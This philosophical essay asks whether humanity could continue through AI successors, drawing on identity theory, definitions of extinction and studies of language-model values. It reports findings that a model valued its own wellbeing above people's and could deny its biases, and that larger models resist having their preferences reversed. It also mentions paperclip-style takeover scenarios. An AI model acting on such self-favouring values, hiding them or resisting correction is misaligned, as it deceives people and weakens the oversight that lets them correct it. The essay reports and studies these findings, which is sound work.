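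Whether it is right to exclude them depends on what we are. An animalist could accept H by changing her view slightly to say that each of us is a living organism of some species properly related to *Homo sapiens*, a view Sauchelli calls H-animalism. The related species might have to belong to the genus *Homo* and keep features such as walking on two legs, using tools and having language. Sauchelli leaves open whether H-animalism is plausible, because H is a set of alternatives that may be open-ended, which seems a poor way to describe anybody's nature. Similarly, saying that water is H₂O "or something properly related to it" would not tell us what water is.

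On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, and most versions imply that we have H now but could lose it and still exist. This creates a problem for transhumanists who expect to live on as uploads if they define human extinction as the disappearance of everything that has H, because humanity would then go extinct on the day the last person successfully uploaded. They have to give up either that definition or the belief that they could survive without H.

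Other supporters of the psychological approach think that minds like ours need particular biological equipment. Sauchelli offers them an amended property, H*, which adds a biological nervous system that supports the required mental structures. One could object that mental states make someone one of us, and that the nervous system matters only because the laws of nature happen to make those states depend on it. Supporters can reply that they only need a definition that picks out the right beings. That seems fair if the purpose is to think about risks in the actual world, where nobody can change the laws of nature.

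H-animalism and H* lead to different conclusions about Sauchelli's case of gradual replacement, in which people keep only their nervous systems or the upper parts of their brains. Sauchelli cites Guay and Pradeu's account, partly based on Hull's work, that an organism lasts as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough. Gradual replacement would remove so much of that organisation that an H-animalist would have to call the result extinction, even if the procedure worked perfectly. But these people would still seem to have H*, because they have kept their nervous systems. Sauchelli advises anyone who sees no extinction here to adopt a psychological theory of what we are. They should then stop saying that AI threatens us as beings who are essentially *Homo sapiens*.

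The psychological approach also has an odd consequence. Sauchelli points out that if continuous memory is essential to our survival, a mass interruption of the causal chains that sustain our memories may have to count as an existential risk. Suppose everyone woke up tomorrow in good health, able to speak and work, but with no memory of their lives. On a strict memory theory, we would all have ceased to exist overnight. Yet the people who woke up could have children, run the farms and read our books. It seems much more natural to say that humanity had survived a disaster.

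This case challenges Sauchelli's opening assumption that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings. He defends it by saying that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. He also treats "us" as the sum of you, me and everyone else. But if a theory of persons can imply that all of us are gone while humanity remains, a theory of what each of us is can't by itself settle what humanity is. Sauchelli says in a footnote that other approaches, such as treating humanity as an abstract entity, would not substantially change his main points. The memory case suggests that treating humanity this way might change at least the verdict about extinction.

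His account is more useful for the question of when an AI would be the same kind of thing as we are. The answer depends on the theory:

- On animalism and H-animalism, no non-biological AI can be one of us, however intelligent it is.
- On a psychological view that requires biology, an AI could be one of us if it had consciousness and the biological material that consciousness needs, which might not have to be human material.
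- On a functionalist view, where the organisation of mental states is what counts, an AI could be one of us whatever it was made of, provided that it had the consciousness and continuity that the theory requires.

Few people in the debate are thinking of a partly biological AI, though Lavazza and Vilaça consider hybrids with brain organoids, which would come close. Sauchelli says that for a functionalist, the machines might be "our exceptionally gifted brethren". He imagines AI systems that try to help *Homo sapiens* after an environmental catastrophe and fail, leaving only the AI systems. Functionalists would have reason to think this is at least better than a future in which *Homo sapiens* simply died out. The case closely resembles the slow climate disaster that Lavazza and Vilaça plan for.

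Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, can be part of humanity, because he worries that our kind of consciousness may need a biological basis. He adds that an AI might still deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity, as some animals do.

Even if he is wrong to doubt it, a conscious machine might not continue humanity. H requires a relation to *Homo sapiens*, but the functionalist condition concerns only what the machine is like, so a Martian with the right sort of mind would also meet it. Sauchelli could accept this and say that the Martian is one of us, in the sense of being the same kind of thing. But humanity would not survive our extinction merely because there were Martians. To continue humanity, the machines would also need some connection with the people who came before them. The machines in Case C have one, because people made and taught them.

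### How the definition decides the verdict

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes three of at least six types of extinction that humanity could undergo. As mentioned earlier, terminal extinction is the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, and final extinction is its disappearance without successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack something that one thinks they ought to have, such as consciousness.

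Torres illustrates these with a standard example from writing on AI risk, in which a powerful AI tries to make as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone to use their atoms. This would be a terminal extinction, since *Homo sapiens* would be gone. It would not be a final one, because the AI would remain, and Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. It would be a normative extinction for anyone who wants the future to contain more than paperclips.

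Taken literally, "anything that comes after us" includes rats living in our ruins, so final extinction would hardly ever happen. It seems better to limit successors to people's descendants and the things people made. The paperclip machine would still be a successor, though, so avoiding final extinction is not much of an achievement.

Humanity could outlast *Homo sapiens* on both Ord's and Bostrom's definitions. Ord's includes new moral agents that people give rise to, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* proposes explicitly adding humanity's "descendants" to it. Bostrom's includes all "Earth-originating intelligent life", and his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development.

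In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) builds up a similar definition in steps. She first tries defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. One fault is that humanity can't last forever, since the universe will eventually become unable to support life, so the definition must specify premature extinction. Another is that a change of species is not in itself a cause for concern. If other beings replaced *Homo sapiens*, she thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that they had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special.

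She then considers "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but finds that this is not quite right either. If people or relevantly similar successors were doing well on other planets, an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. But if life on Earth died out, the happy lives of unrelated aliens elsewhere should not make our extinction any less of a loss. So she arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She also considers broader definitions, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, could be about as bad without causing extinction.

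The table applies these definitions to the three cases in which machines act for themselves. It is based on the assumption that a machine can count as life, which a biologist might dispute.

| What has to continue | Case B: humanoid robots with unrelated goals | Case C: machines with human values but no human shape | Case D: robots with named people's memories and character |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* (if not, terminal extinction) | Ended | Ended | Ended |
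| *Homo sapiens* or any successor (if not, final extinction) | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Successors with whatever they ought to have (if not, normative extinction) | Ended, on most people's standards | Continues, unless something required is missing | Continues, unless something required is missing |
| People and any moral agents to whom they give rise | Ended, unless the robots are moral agents | Continues, if the machines are moral agents | Continues, if the robots are moral agents |
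| Earth-originating intelligent life | Continues, if the robots are intelligent enough | Continues | Continues |
| Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Continues, if the robots are also sentient | Continues, if the machines are sentient | Continues, if the robots are sentient |

Cases C and D get the same verdict in every row. The robots in Case D have the memories and character of particular people, which might matter a great deal to those people, but neither this nor human shape affects whether humanity continues.

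More surprisingly, human values make very little difference. They matter directly only to someone who thinks successors ought to have them and would call it a normative extinction if they didn't. They might also matter indirectly, by helping to make the machines moral agents, as Ord requires. But a machine civilisation with values completely foreign to ours could still be intelligent and sentient, and it would have originated on Earth, so Bostrom's phrase and Greaves's would both cover it. People who hold the transmission view therefore can't simply borrow these definitions, because under either one humanity could continue without any human values.

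Neither definition requires a connection with human beings. If crows evolved after the last human death until they were as intelligent and sentient as we are, they would be Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but it would be strange to say that humanity had survived as crows. Greaves says that the beings who replaced us could result from mutations in a competitor species, and that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She makes no mistake here, because she is defining a catastrophe and not humanity, but her definition therefore doesn't show that humanity would still exist. Ord's proposal handles the crows better, since they would count only if we had given rise to them.

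Greaves goes further in a footnote, saying that human extinction after a takeover by a non-sentient AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare. Such a future might be very good, but for Greaves its goodness would depend on those beings and their welfare, and they could be entirely unlike us.

This is why people can agree that human extinction would be terrible and still want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes one person who wants to preserve our species and another who is indifferent to its survival, or would even favour replacing it with a successor species that seems superior. Both could say they oppose human extinction. Torres considers the statement meaningless until the speaker explains what "human extinction" means and which aspect of it is bad. Torres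 argues that if "humanity" refers to our species, people who want posthumans to take over should count as pro-extinctionists, because *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans.

That last step depends on a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and not everyone who uses a wide definition wants them to take over. Someone could include successors in "humanity" only because she expects people to evolve, and still work hard to keep *Homo sapiens* alive. Torres is right, though, that a wide definition can hide a disagreement. If a government promised its citizens that "humanity" would survive the climate disaster, but meant the machines in Case C, they could reasonably complain that it had misled them.

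### Whether the successors would be categorically distinct

Lavazza and Vilaça want some human value to outlast us, so they care how much our successors would differ from us. Glannon objects that successors with silicon brains would be categorically distinct from us, an objection Lavazza and Vilaça address in their reply to him. If he is right, building them would replace one kind of being with another rather than continue the same kind in new material.

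Lavazza and Vilaça base their answer partly on an experiment by Mei and colleagues, who gave AI chatbots behavioural tests of traits such as trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation, along with a standard questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits. ChatGPT-4's results closely resembled those of people sampled at random from many countries. The chatbots also changed their behaviour in response to earlier interactions and to the situation, in a way that looked like learning. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that it is uncertain whether artificial successors would be a categorically different species.

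The experiment shows only that the chatbots resembled people. A dolphin looks much like an ichthyosaur, a marine reptile that died out long before dolphins existed, and nobody concludes that ichthyosaurs continue in dolphins. The chatbots' resemblance to people is also limited. On a personality questionnaire, a chatbot can give the typical human answer about whether it enjoys parties without ever having been to one, whereas a person who says yes has usually been to some. A newer model might resemble people even more closely, but that still wouldn't make it a continuation of them.

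Likeness does not answer the objection about categories either. A flight simulator and an aeroplane can behave alike with the same pilot at the controls, yet they belong to different categories. Whether a machine and a person differ in category depends on which features define the category. An animalist would say that being an organism is one of those features and that tests of fairness are irrelevant to it. A functionalist might take the results as weak evidence of similar organisation, though quite different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

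Lavazza and Vilaça also make a more promising point. They admit that the divide between us and our successors would be strong in one sense, and not comparable to the evolution of one species from another. But they point out that humans would have programmed the successors to behave according to our better angels. This gives the machines a history that connects them with us. The chatbots' resemblance to people has such a history too, since they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If a machine on a distant planet had given the same answers by chance, it would have been just as similar to us but would have had no connection to us.

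The best version of Lavazza and Vilaça's reply would rely on how the successors came to be like us. The machines in Case C would descend from people both by being made by them and by learning from them. They would share some of our nature, though how much depends on whether they have minds. This is a real kind of continuity, and much more than the crows would have. It would let Lavazza and Vilaça say that the successors were humanity's heirs, and perhaps that human culture was continuing.

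If machines carried on humanity's values, that would not show that they were humanity. Suppose the singers in a village choir record everything they know and train machines to sing in the same style. When the last singer dies, the machines go on performing the old songs and composing new ones. The village's music has continued because of the singers. But if a visitor asked whether anyone still lived in the village, we would have to tell him about the machines, because a simple yes would mislead him.

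## What people count as the same person or the same institution

On the main theories of personal identity, values are at most one part of what makes someone the same person, but ordinary people often seem to give them more weight. In 1848 an iron rod went through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, and turned a mild and responsible man into an impulsive and foul-tempered one. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". If character matters this much, a robot with Anna's character may seem to have most of what it needs to be her. Several experiments on how people make such judgements appear to support this.

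### Losing one's conscience

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, an accountant in 2049 who injures his head in a car accident. Surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue. In one version of the story he then thinks and acts as before, and in each of the others he has lost one capacity. Participants rated their agreement that the recipient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

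The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when Jim could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he had lost all his memories, and also when he had lost all his desires. The average crossed the neutral point, to 4.8, only when he had lost his conscience and could neither tell right from wrong nor feel for people who suffered. So people leaned towards saying that Jim survived total amnesia, and leaned by less than a point towards saying that he did not survive becoming amoral.

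In another study by Strohminger and Nichols, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61, personality traits such as shyness 52, and memories 39. Among the memories, forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20, while losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53. The researchers conclude that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with relationships. The order was similar when 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years. Changes in the friend's morals averaged 62, in his personality 45 and in his memory 36.

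These are imaginary cases, and people may react differently to someone they know. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients with one of three diseases, most of them describing a husband, wife or partner. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Frontotemporal dementia, in its behavioural form, can make people dishonest, tactless and cold. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

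A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of change contributed when the others stayed fixed. The coefficient for moral change was 0.73, so relatives who reported one standard deviation more moral change tended to report 0.73 standard deviations more identity change. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15, and amnesia had no measurable effect.

The finding about amnesia is less certain than it sounds. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for amnesia was about half the estimate for moral change, and the sample was too small to show whether the amnesia estimate was more than chance. Each relative also supplied both ratings, so a woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge his honesty more harshly as a result.

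Strohminger and Nichols suggest that morals might matter so much because people keep track of one another partly to know whom to trust, and moral character is the best guide to that. The survey of relatives fits this idea. Moral change was associated with a worse relationship, and the feeling that the patient was no longer the same person fully accounted for that link. A wife who says her husband is gone may mostly be describing what has happened to their marriage.

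### Nations, bands and hedge trimmers

People also say that a country or a club is no longer what it was. In *Normative judgments and individual essence* (2015), De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues tested whether this depends on what the speaker thinks is good. They gave 234 participants a story about a nation, university, conference, band or scientific paper that got better or worse. The imaginary country of Bellshore, for example, went from mostly teaching its people to speak freely to mostly teaching them to discriminate, or the other way round.

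The average rating was 5.67 after a change for the worse and 4.99 after a change for the better, on a scale where 7 meant that the thing was no longer the same. Both are well above the midpoint, so even an improvement seemed to disrupt identity, though less than a decline did. In a second study, 244 participants considered a conference or a scout club that had become more liberal or more conservative. Conservatives were somewhat more likely to say that it had lost its identity when it became more liberal, and liberals when it became more conservative.

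De Freitas and colleagues think people assume by default that a thing's essence is good. To test this, they told 640 people about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional college in Nazi Germany that taught academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some participants read that its real essence was academic, and others that it was Nazi. A new rector then dropped one half of the curriculum. When the essence was academic, participants thought the institute's identity had changed more if it kept only the Nazi courses (6.00) than if it kept only the academic ones (4.45). When the essence was Nazi, the pattern reversed, and participants thought its identity had changed more if it kept only the academic courses (5.46 against 4.04).

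So two people could agree on every fact about a group of machines and still disagree about whether a human institution continued in them, because they valued different things about the institution. Someone who says humanity would live on in the machines of Case C may partly be saying that she approves of them.

In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia argue that purpose matters more than goodness. They reused three of these cases and added one about a hedge trimmer called Snippy. In their version of the Iserlohn story, the rector might keep the institute teaching, or close every course and turn it into either an aid organisation for Jews or a centre for chemical weapons research. A change could thus be good or bad, whether it preserved the original purpose or destroyed it. The table gives average ratings from 1 (the original no longer exists) to 7 (it still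 exists).

| | Purpose kept | Purpose lost | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4.24 | 2.75 | 3.83 | 3.15 |
| Band | 4.00 | 2.29 | 3.43 | 2.87 |
| Scientific paper | 3.94 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 3.01 |
| Hedge trimmer | 4.35 | 3.47 | 4.02 | 3.81 |

In every case, losing the purpose lowered the ratings more than getting worse did. For the paper and the hedge trimmer, getting better or worse made no reliable difference. Rose and colleagues then ran a second experiment on each case and used an algorithm to search for the pattern of causes that best fitted the answers. In all four models, the only direct cause of judgements about survival was whether participants thought the thing still fitted its purpose. The researchers' explanation is that people usually take a thing's purpose to be something good, so a change for the worse looks like a departure from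 that purpose.

These results suggest that some people would consider a university the same one if machines kept teaching other machines there. They might be less willing to say this of a hospital that machines kept clean and fully staffed on a planet with no patients. But Rose and colleagues did not test judgements about persons, and it is unclear what purpose people would attribute to Anna or to humanity.

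### What "not the same person" means

A woman who says that her husband isn't the same man since the war is denying that he is like he was before (qualitative similarity), while taking for granted that he is still the same person (numerical identity).

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many experiments on personal identity fail to separate these two relations, and so don't support the conclusions psychologists have drawn about identity. Urminsky and Bartels give an example of how easily people move between the two. Someone whose grandmother has lost much of her mind may say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and also "I visited my grandmother today" without sensing a contradiction.

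The objection works better against some of the questions than others. The pill study asked for a percentage, but numerical identity does not come in degrees. The pill with the highest moral score, at 74 per cent, removed psychopathy. Taken literally, that score would mean participants thought that curing a psychopath came close to killing him. The statement that the recipient "is still Jim" is harder to read as a question about similarity. So is the Bellshore question that asked participants whether they agreed with a man who thinks the original country no longer exists. But even these can be read more loosely, because people say that the country they grew up in no longer exists when they mean that it has changed a great deal.

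De Freitas and three co-authors (2018) replied that the simplest interpretation of the findings is that people see moral goodness as the quality that defines a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." But the similarity reading is just as simple. It requires only the assumption that people give morals a lot of weight when they judge how much someone has changed, which is plausible if they care more about morals than about minor traits. In later experiments with 2,446 participants, researchers used simple cases about objects to illustrate the two senses of "same", then asked which one applied to people who had changed. They concluded that the earlier studies had measured similarity.

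A third possibility is that "the same person" has a second meaning that involves more than similarity. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe starts from the fact that the man after the accident is obviously Phineas Gage in one sense. He compares the sense in which the man is not Gage to a second sense of words like "scientist". A woman who runs a laboratory but doesn't care whether her results are true is a scientist by profession, yet people may say that she is not really a scientist. Similarly, Gage's friends could have meant that he no longer lived up to what had made him Gage. This would explain why the judgements depend so much on values, but Gage still survived in the ordinary sense, which is the sense Anna is asking about.

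The pattern seems reliable. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry, *The essential moral self*, that lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong (2025), who also compared morality with ideology and religion. But replication can't settle what the participants meant. All the participants in the 2014 studies were American. A review by Strohminger, Knobe and George Newman (2017) discusses the belief that people have a "true self", who they really are deep down, and that it is morally good. The review describes this belief as stable across cultures. The belief is related but not the same, since a man who betrays his true self is still the same person.

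The pattern also varies with who is judging. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of research by a team that followed up the 2014 paper, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, and sometimes none. We would expect this if people were judging whether someone still had the qualities that they, as judges, cared about.

### Losing values and sharing them

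Suppose that Starmans and Bloom are wrong, and that people really do believe that someone who loses her values ceases to exist. This would still not help Anna's robot, because there are two different claims here:

- Necessary condition: if a later being lacks Anna's values, it is not Anna.
- Sufficient condition: if a later being has Anna's values, it is Anna.

Keeping the same values could be necessary for remaining the same person without being sufficient. The experiments in which a person loses his conscience test only whether it is necessary, since Jim keeps his body, his history and most of his brain throughout. To test whether it is sufficient, an experimenter would have to keep the values and change everything else, as in the case of Anna's friend Beth. Few participants seem likely to say that Beth was Anna.

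Two more of the 2014 studies seem closer to the robot's case. In one, 318 people imagined that Jim's soul had moved into a new body, and thought that his moral traits were more likely than his memories to come with it. In the other, 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of the trials where it was an option, and messiness in 6 per cent. But participants in these studies knew from the start that the soul or true self had moved, and only had to say what would go with it. Anna's neighbours, by contrast, can see that the robot is honest and want to know whether she is there.

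An older experiment described by De Freitas and colleagues comes nearer to a test. Participants read either that Jim had received the brain of an actress called Marsha or that he had only had plastic surgery to look like her. In the brain transplant group, 45 per cent thought that his identity had changed, compared with 15 per cent in the surgery group. So more than half thought that he was still Jim with Marsha's entire brain, and presumably her values too. Those participants are unlikely to think that her values alone would change his identity.

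Earlier studies suggested that people can think of one person as several individuals at once, which would let them accept both R1 and R2 as Anna. But *Is personal identity intransitive?* reports that most participants do not do this when they have any reason to favour one individual over another. People might, for instance, favour the robot that the builders finished first. This is a guess, because the experiments on conscience, institutions and purpose concerned human beings, organisations and ordinary objects, and people may think about machines differently.

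Even the first claim is hard to accept as a claim about identity itself. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral improvement disrupts identity more than memory loss does. If that were literally true, a thief who reformed in prison might cease to exist, and the prison would then have to release the reformed man because he was not the person who stole.

Popular opinion can also be wrong about what survives. Rose and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged whether a rock that supplied minerals to micro-organisms still existed after it was slightly dented or ground to powder. People's answers depended on whether the rock kept supplying minerals, and the amount of damage made no detectable difference. Two of the three authors conclude that philosophers should ignore ordinary judgements about whether objects still exist, because these rest on a superstition that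 everything has a purpose.

But philosophers can't ignore such judgements only when it suits them. The brain-transplant objection to animalism also rests on an ordinary judgement, and someone who relies on it while ignoring people's judgements about rocks has to explain why their judgements about brains are more trustworthy.

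## Whether an artifact can hold values or only display them

Anna's neighbours can see that her robot tells the truth even when a lie would save it trouble. They can't see whether the robot values honesty or only behaves as an honest woman would. The same doubt affects the machines of Case C, which hold human values by definition, though the definition doesn't say what holding them involves. When people talk of transmitting their values to a machine, they could mean any of four things:

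- **Storing a record of the values.** A library with a thousand books on kindness does this.
- **Acting in accord with them.** A lift does this when its doors reopen for a woman with a pram.
- **Acting on them as reasons.** A hotel porter does this when he holds the doors because he sees that she needs time.
- **Consciously caring about them.** The porter does this too if he would feel bad about letting the doors close on her.

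The lift and the porter do the same thing for the woman, but the lift would also reopen its doors for a falling umbrella, and it would do nothing if she called out from the end of the corridor. The porter responds to her need for help, so he acts differently when that need changes. This suggests testing a machine by changing the situation until its usual behaviour no longer serves the value, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

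| What the makers pass on | Case A: the archive | Case C: machines with human knowledge and values |
|---|---|---|
| A record | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour in accord with the values | No, because it does nothing | Yes |
| The values as reasons for acting | No | Probably |
| Conscious caring | No | Unknown |

The machines in Case C probably act on reasons because they have to last. They live on a planet that no builder ever saw, and fixed routines would sooner or later produce the wrong behaviour there, as a lift would if people stopped using doors. Whether they care is a separate matter. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes being open to emotions about it, so if emotions require consciousness, unconscious machines could act on human values for ever without valuing anything. (Someone who wants the practice of valuing to continue, as Shiffrin does, would then have lost it.)

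### Chatbots in economic games

Lavazza and Vilaça's main evidence that machines can resemble people is *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. The study is now dated because its chatbots were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers described their results as a snapshot.

They compared the chatbots with 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 19,719 had taken a Big Five personality test, and the others, mostly students, had played economic games in class. Each chatbot answered every question and played every role 30 times. The six games included the dictator game, in which a player divides a sum of money with someone who has no say, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do best by betraying the other but do better together if both cooperate.

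On the personality test, GPT-4 scored higher than 32 per cent of people on agreeableness and 63 per cent on conscientiousness, with its other three scores in between. GPT-3.5 was also within the human range, though it scored higher than only 5 per cent of people on openness. In the games, the chatbots were more generous than most people. GPT-4 always offered half the money in the dictator game and cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45.1 per cent for people.

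Mei and colleagues then ran a kind of Turing test. They repeatedly drew one of GPT-4's actions and one person's action at random, and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 passed, with the more typical action in 45.2 per cent of the draws, the less typical one in 31.3 per cent, and ties in the rest. But the test rewards being typical, and as the researchers point out, a machine that always chose the most common human action could never lose. A printed list of the most common actions would therefore pass too, though it would be little more than a page from the archive in Case A.

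They also asked what the chatbots seemed to be aiming at, using this formula:

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A completely selfish player has b = 1 and a completely selfless one has b = 0. Averaged over the games, b = 0.5 predicted the chatbots best and b = 0.6 predicted people best. The researchers say only that the chatbots act "as if" they were maximising a payoff weighted by b. They couldn't pay the chatbots, so they asked them how they would play, and it's easy to be generous when no real money is at stake.

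The chatbots' apparent aims also changed with their instructions. In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer leaves both sides with nothing. GPT-4 would accept as little as $1 in most sessions when the researchers told it to answer as a mathematician, but it usually demanded $50 when they told it to answer as a legislator. A person could play both parts too, but we would expect her to have her own view of fairness once she stopped acting.

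Later research made the resemblance harder to deny. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the games to five families of chatbots. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), people talked to a human and a machine at the same time and said which was which. When three AI systems were given suitable prompts, the judges did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. This is strong evidence that machines can imitate people in short conversations, but Anna's neighbours can't learn much from it, because an imitation test measures how good the display is.

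### Whether language models have stable values

A machine that held values would presumably have preferences that didn't change every time somebody rephrased the question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked the models which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

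They first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The researchers then gave every event an average score μ and a variance σ², and fitted the scores so that they predicted the model's choices as well as possible:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

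Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If x scores one point more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x over y about 84 per cent of the time. A single set of scores can predict thousands of choices only if the choices roughly follow one ranking. The predictions became more accurate as the models got larger.

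Consistency alone doesn't show that a machine holds values. A supermarket's price list ranks thousands of goods consistently but doesn't value anything. But Mazeika and colleagues found two signs that the rankings play a role in how the models work. They could partly predict the scores from the models' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the models act on their preferences as reasons, though they only had to name a painting, not save it.

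GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to the researchers, the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. If that is right, makers who judged their successors by what the machines said about equality could pass on quite different values without noticing.

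Other results in the same paper bear on whether makers could choose a machine's values and make them last. The researchers retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members a larger language model had produced from census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Larger models also tended to give low scores to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. That tendency would help values survive for centuries, bad ones as much as good ones.

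Several studies from 2026 give more mixed evidence, because the preferences models express can change with the wording of a question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) measured how much money models would give up for desirable features. Larger models mostly chose sensibly and favored the features and lower prices. But the amounts changed with information about the user and varied widely when the researchers paraphrased the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models a choice between short-term and long-term options in eight framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others' hardly changed.

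Another problem with personality tests, like the one that Mei and colleagues used, is that a chatbot that describes itself as agreeable may not behave that way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models reported about themselves with 2,500 samples of their responses to prompts, and found a gap between the two.

Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret a model that picks option A whichever event is listed there. *Temporal Preference Concepts* holds that such a model has no preference and is only reacting to the surface of the question. Mazeika and colleagues think the model is indifferent and has no other way to show it, because the question forces a choice. As evidence, they show that their scores predict a model's other choices much better if they count such answers as a tie. Indifference seems a good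 explanation when a model cares little either way, but it can't explain why a model would give a different price for the same view after a paraphrase.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which reviews the dispute, credits Mazeika and colleagues' method with 97 per cent consistency when the options swap places, but concludes that the setting in which people deploy a model reshapes its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had found that their rankings barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or buried them in long software logs. These findings are compatible, because a model's preferences can stay stable through changes in wording and irrelevant text and still shift when people deploy it in a different setting.

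People's choices also depend on wording, yet people have values, so this instability doesn't show that language models have none, especially as larger models are usually steadier. But it does create a special difficulty for successors. Users now supply much of the context that shapes a model's choices, whereas in Case C the users are dead and the machines would get their context from one another. If each machine's values depended partly on the others' output, small shifts could spread and add up with no human to notice. The makers would need to give the machines values that stay stable in conversations with one another for far longer than any experiment.

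Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner that, unlike these experiments, was designed to detect conscious caring. The tester asks a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. Mourning the dead could count as evidence too. But Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training held them back, and that a machine that passed might still have no experiences. A model trained on thousands of human descriptions of the soul can talk about the soul, so its answers are poor evidence of what, if anything, it feels. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest giving the successors a fixed lifespan and watching whether they try to postpone the end. This would be poor evidence too, since a machine with any goal has a reason to keep running, whether or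 not it feels anything.

### Surviving without experience

If nobody can tell whether the successors are conscious, it matters a great deal how bad it would be if they were not. In *AI Successors Worth Creating*, Erler builds the best case he can for thinking that it might not be bad at all, even for us. In steps, the case is:

1. Psychological continuity doesn't need an unbroken stream of consciousness, which people don't have anyway.
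2. It may be possible to define beliefs, desires and memories by what they do, so that something could have them without any experience.
3. An unconscious machine could then be psychologically continuous with a person.
4. If psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person, she would survive as that machine.
5. Some things are good for a person whether or not she experiences anything, such as getting what she wants, being virtuous, having knowledge, excelling at something, or having valuable relationships.
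6. So it could be good for her to survive as an unconscious machine.

Erler notes that the second step is controversial. The fourth depends on a disputed theory of identity, and hedonists, who think that only pleasant experience is good for anyone, reject the fifth. But his main doubt is how much such goods are worth without any experience. Besides the sleepwalker who is very good at chess, he imagines someone who uses the extra years to finish an ambitious novel that neither she nor anyone else will ever consciously read. He thinks few people would want to go on like that.

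Real sleepwalkers have poor judgement, which may make the comparison seem worse than it should, although Erler stipulates that this one has extraordinary abilities. The argument also has a difficulty that doesn't depend on how people react to sleepwalkers. The woman who wanted her cathedral built gets what she wants even if the builders finish it after her death. If that is good for her, she gains nothing more by surviving as an unconscious machine that does the work.

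The other goods require the person to exist, but it is less clear that they are possible without experience. Virtue seems to require at least acting on reasons, and many people would say it also requires caring. Anna's husband would want to know whether the robot was ever glad to see him, and if it wasn't, he might well deny that they had a relationship. Knowledge and skill are the best candidates for goods that don't require experience. But if knowledge were very good for an unconscious machine, we might have to feel sorry for a chess program when someone deletes its stored opening moves.

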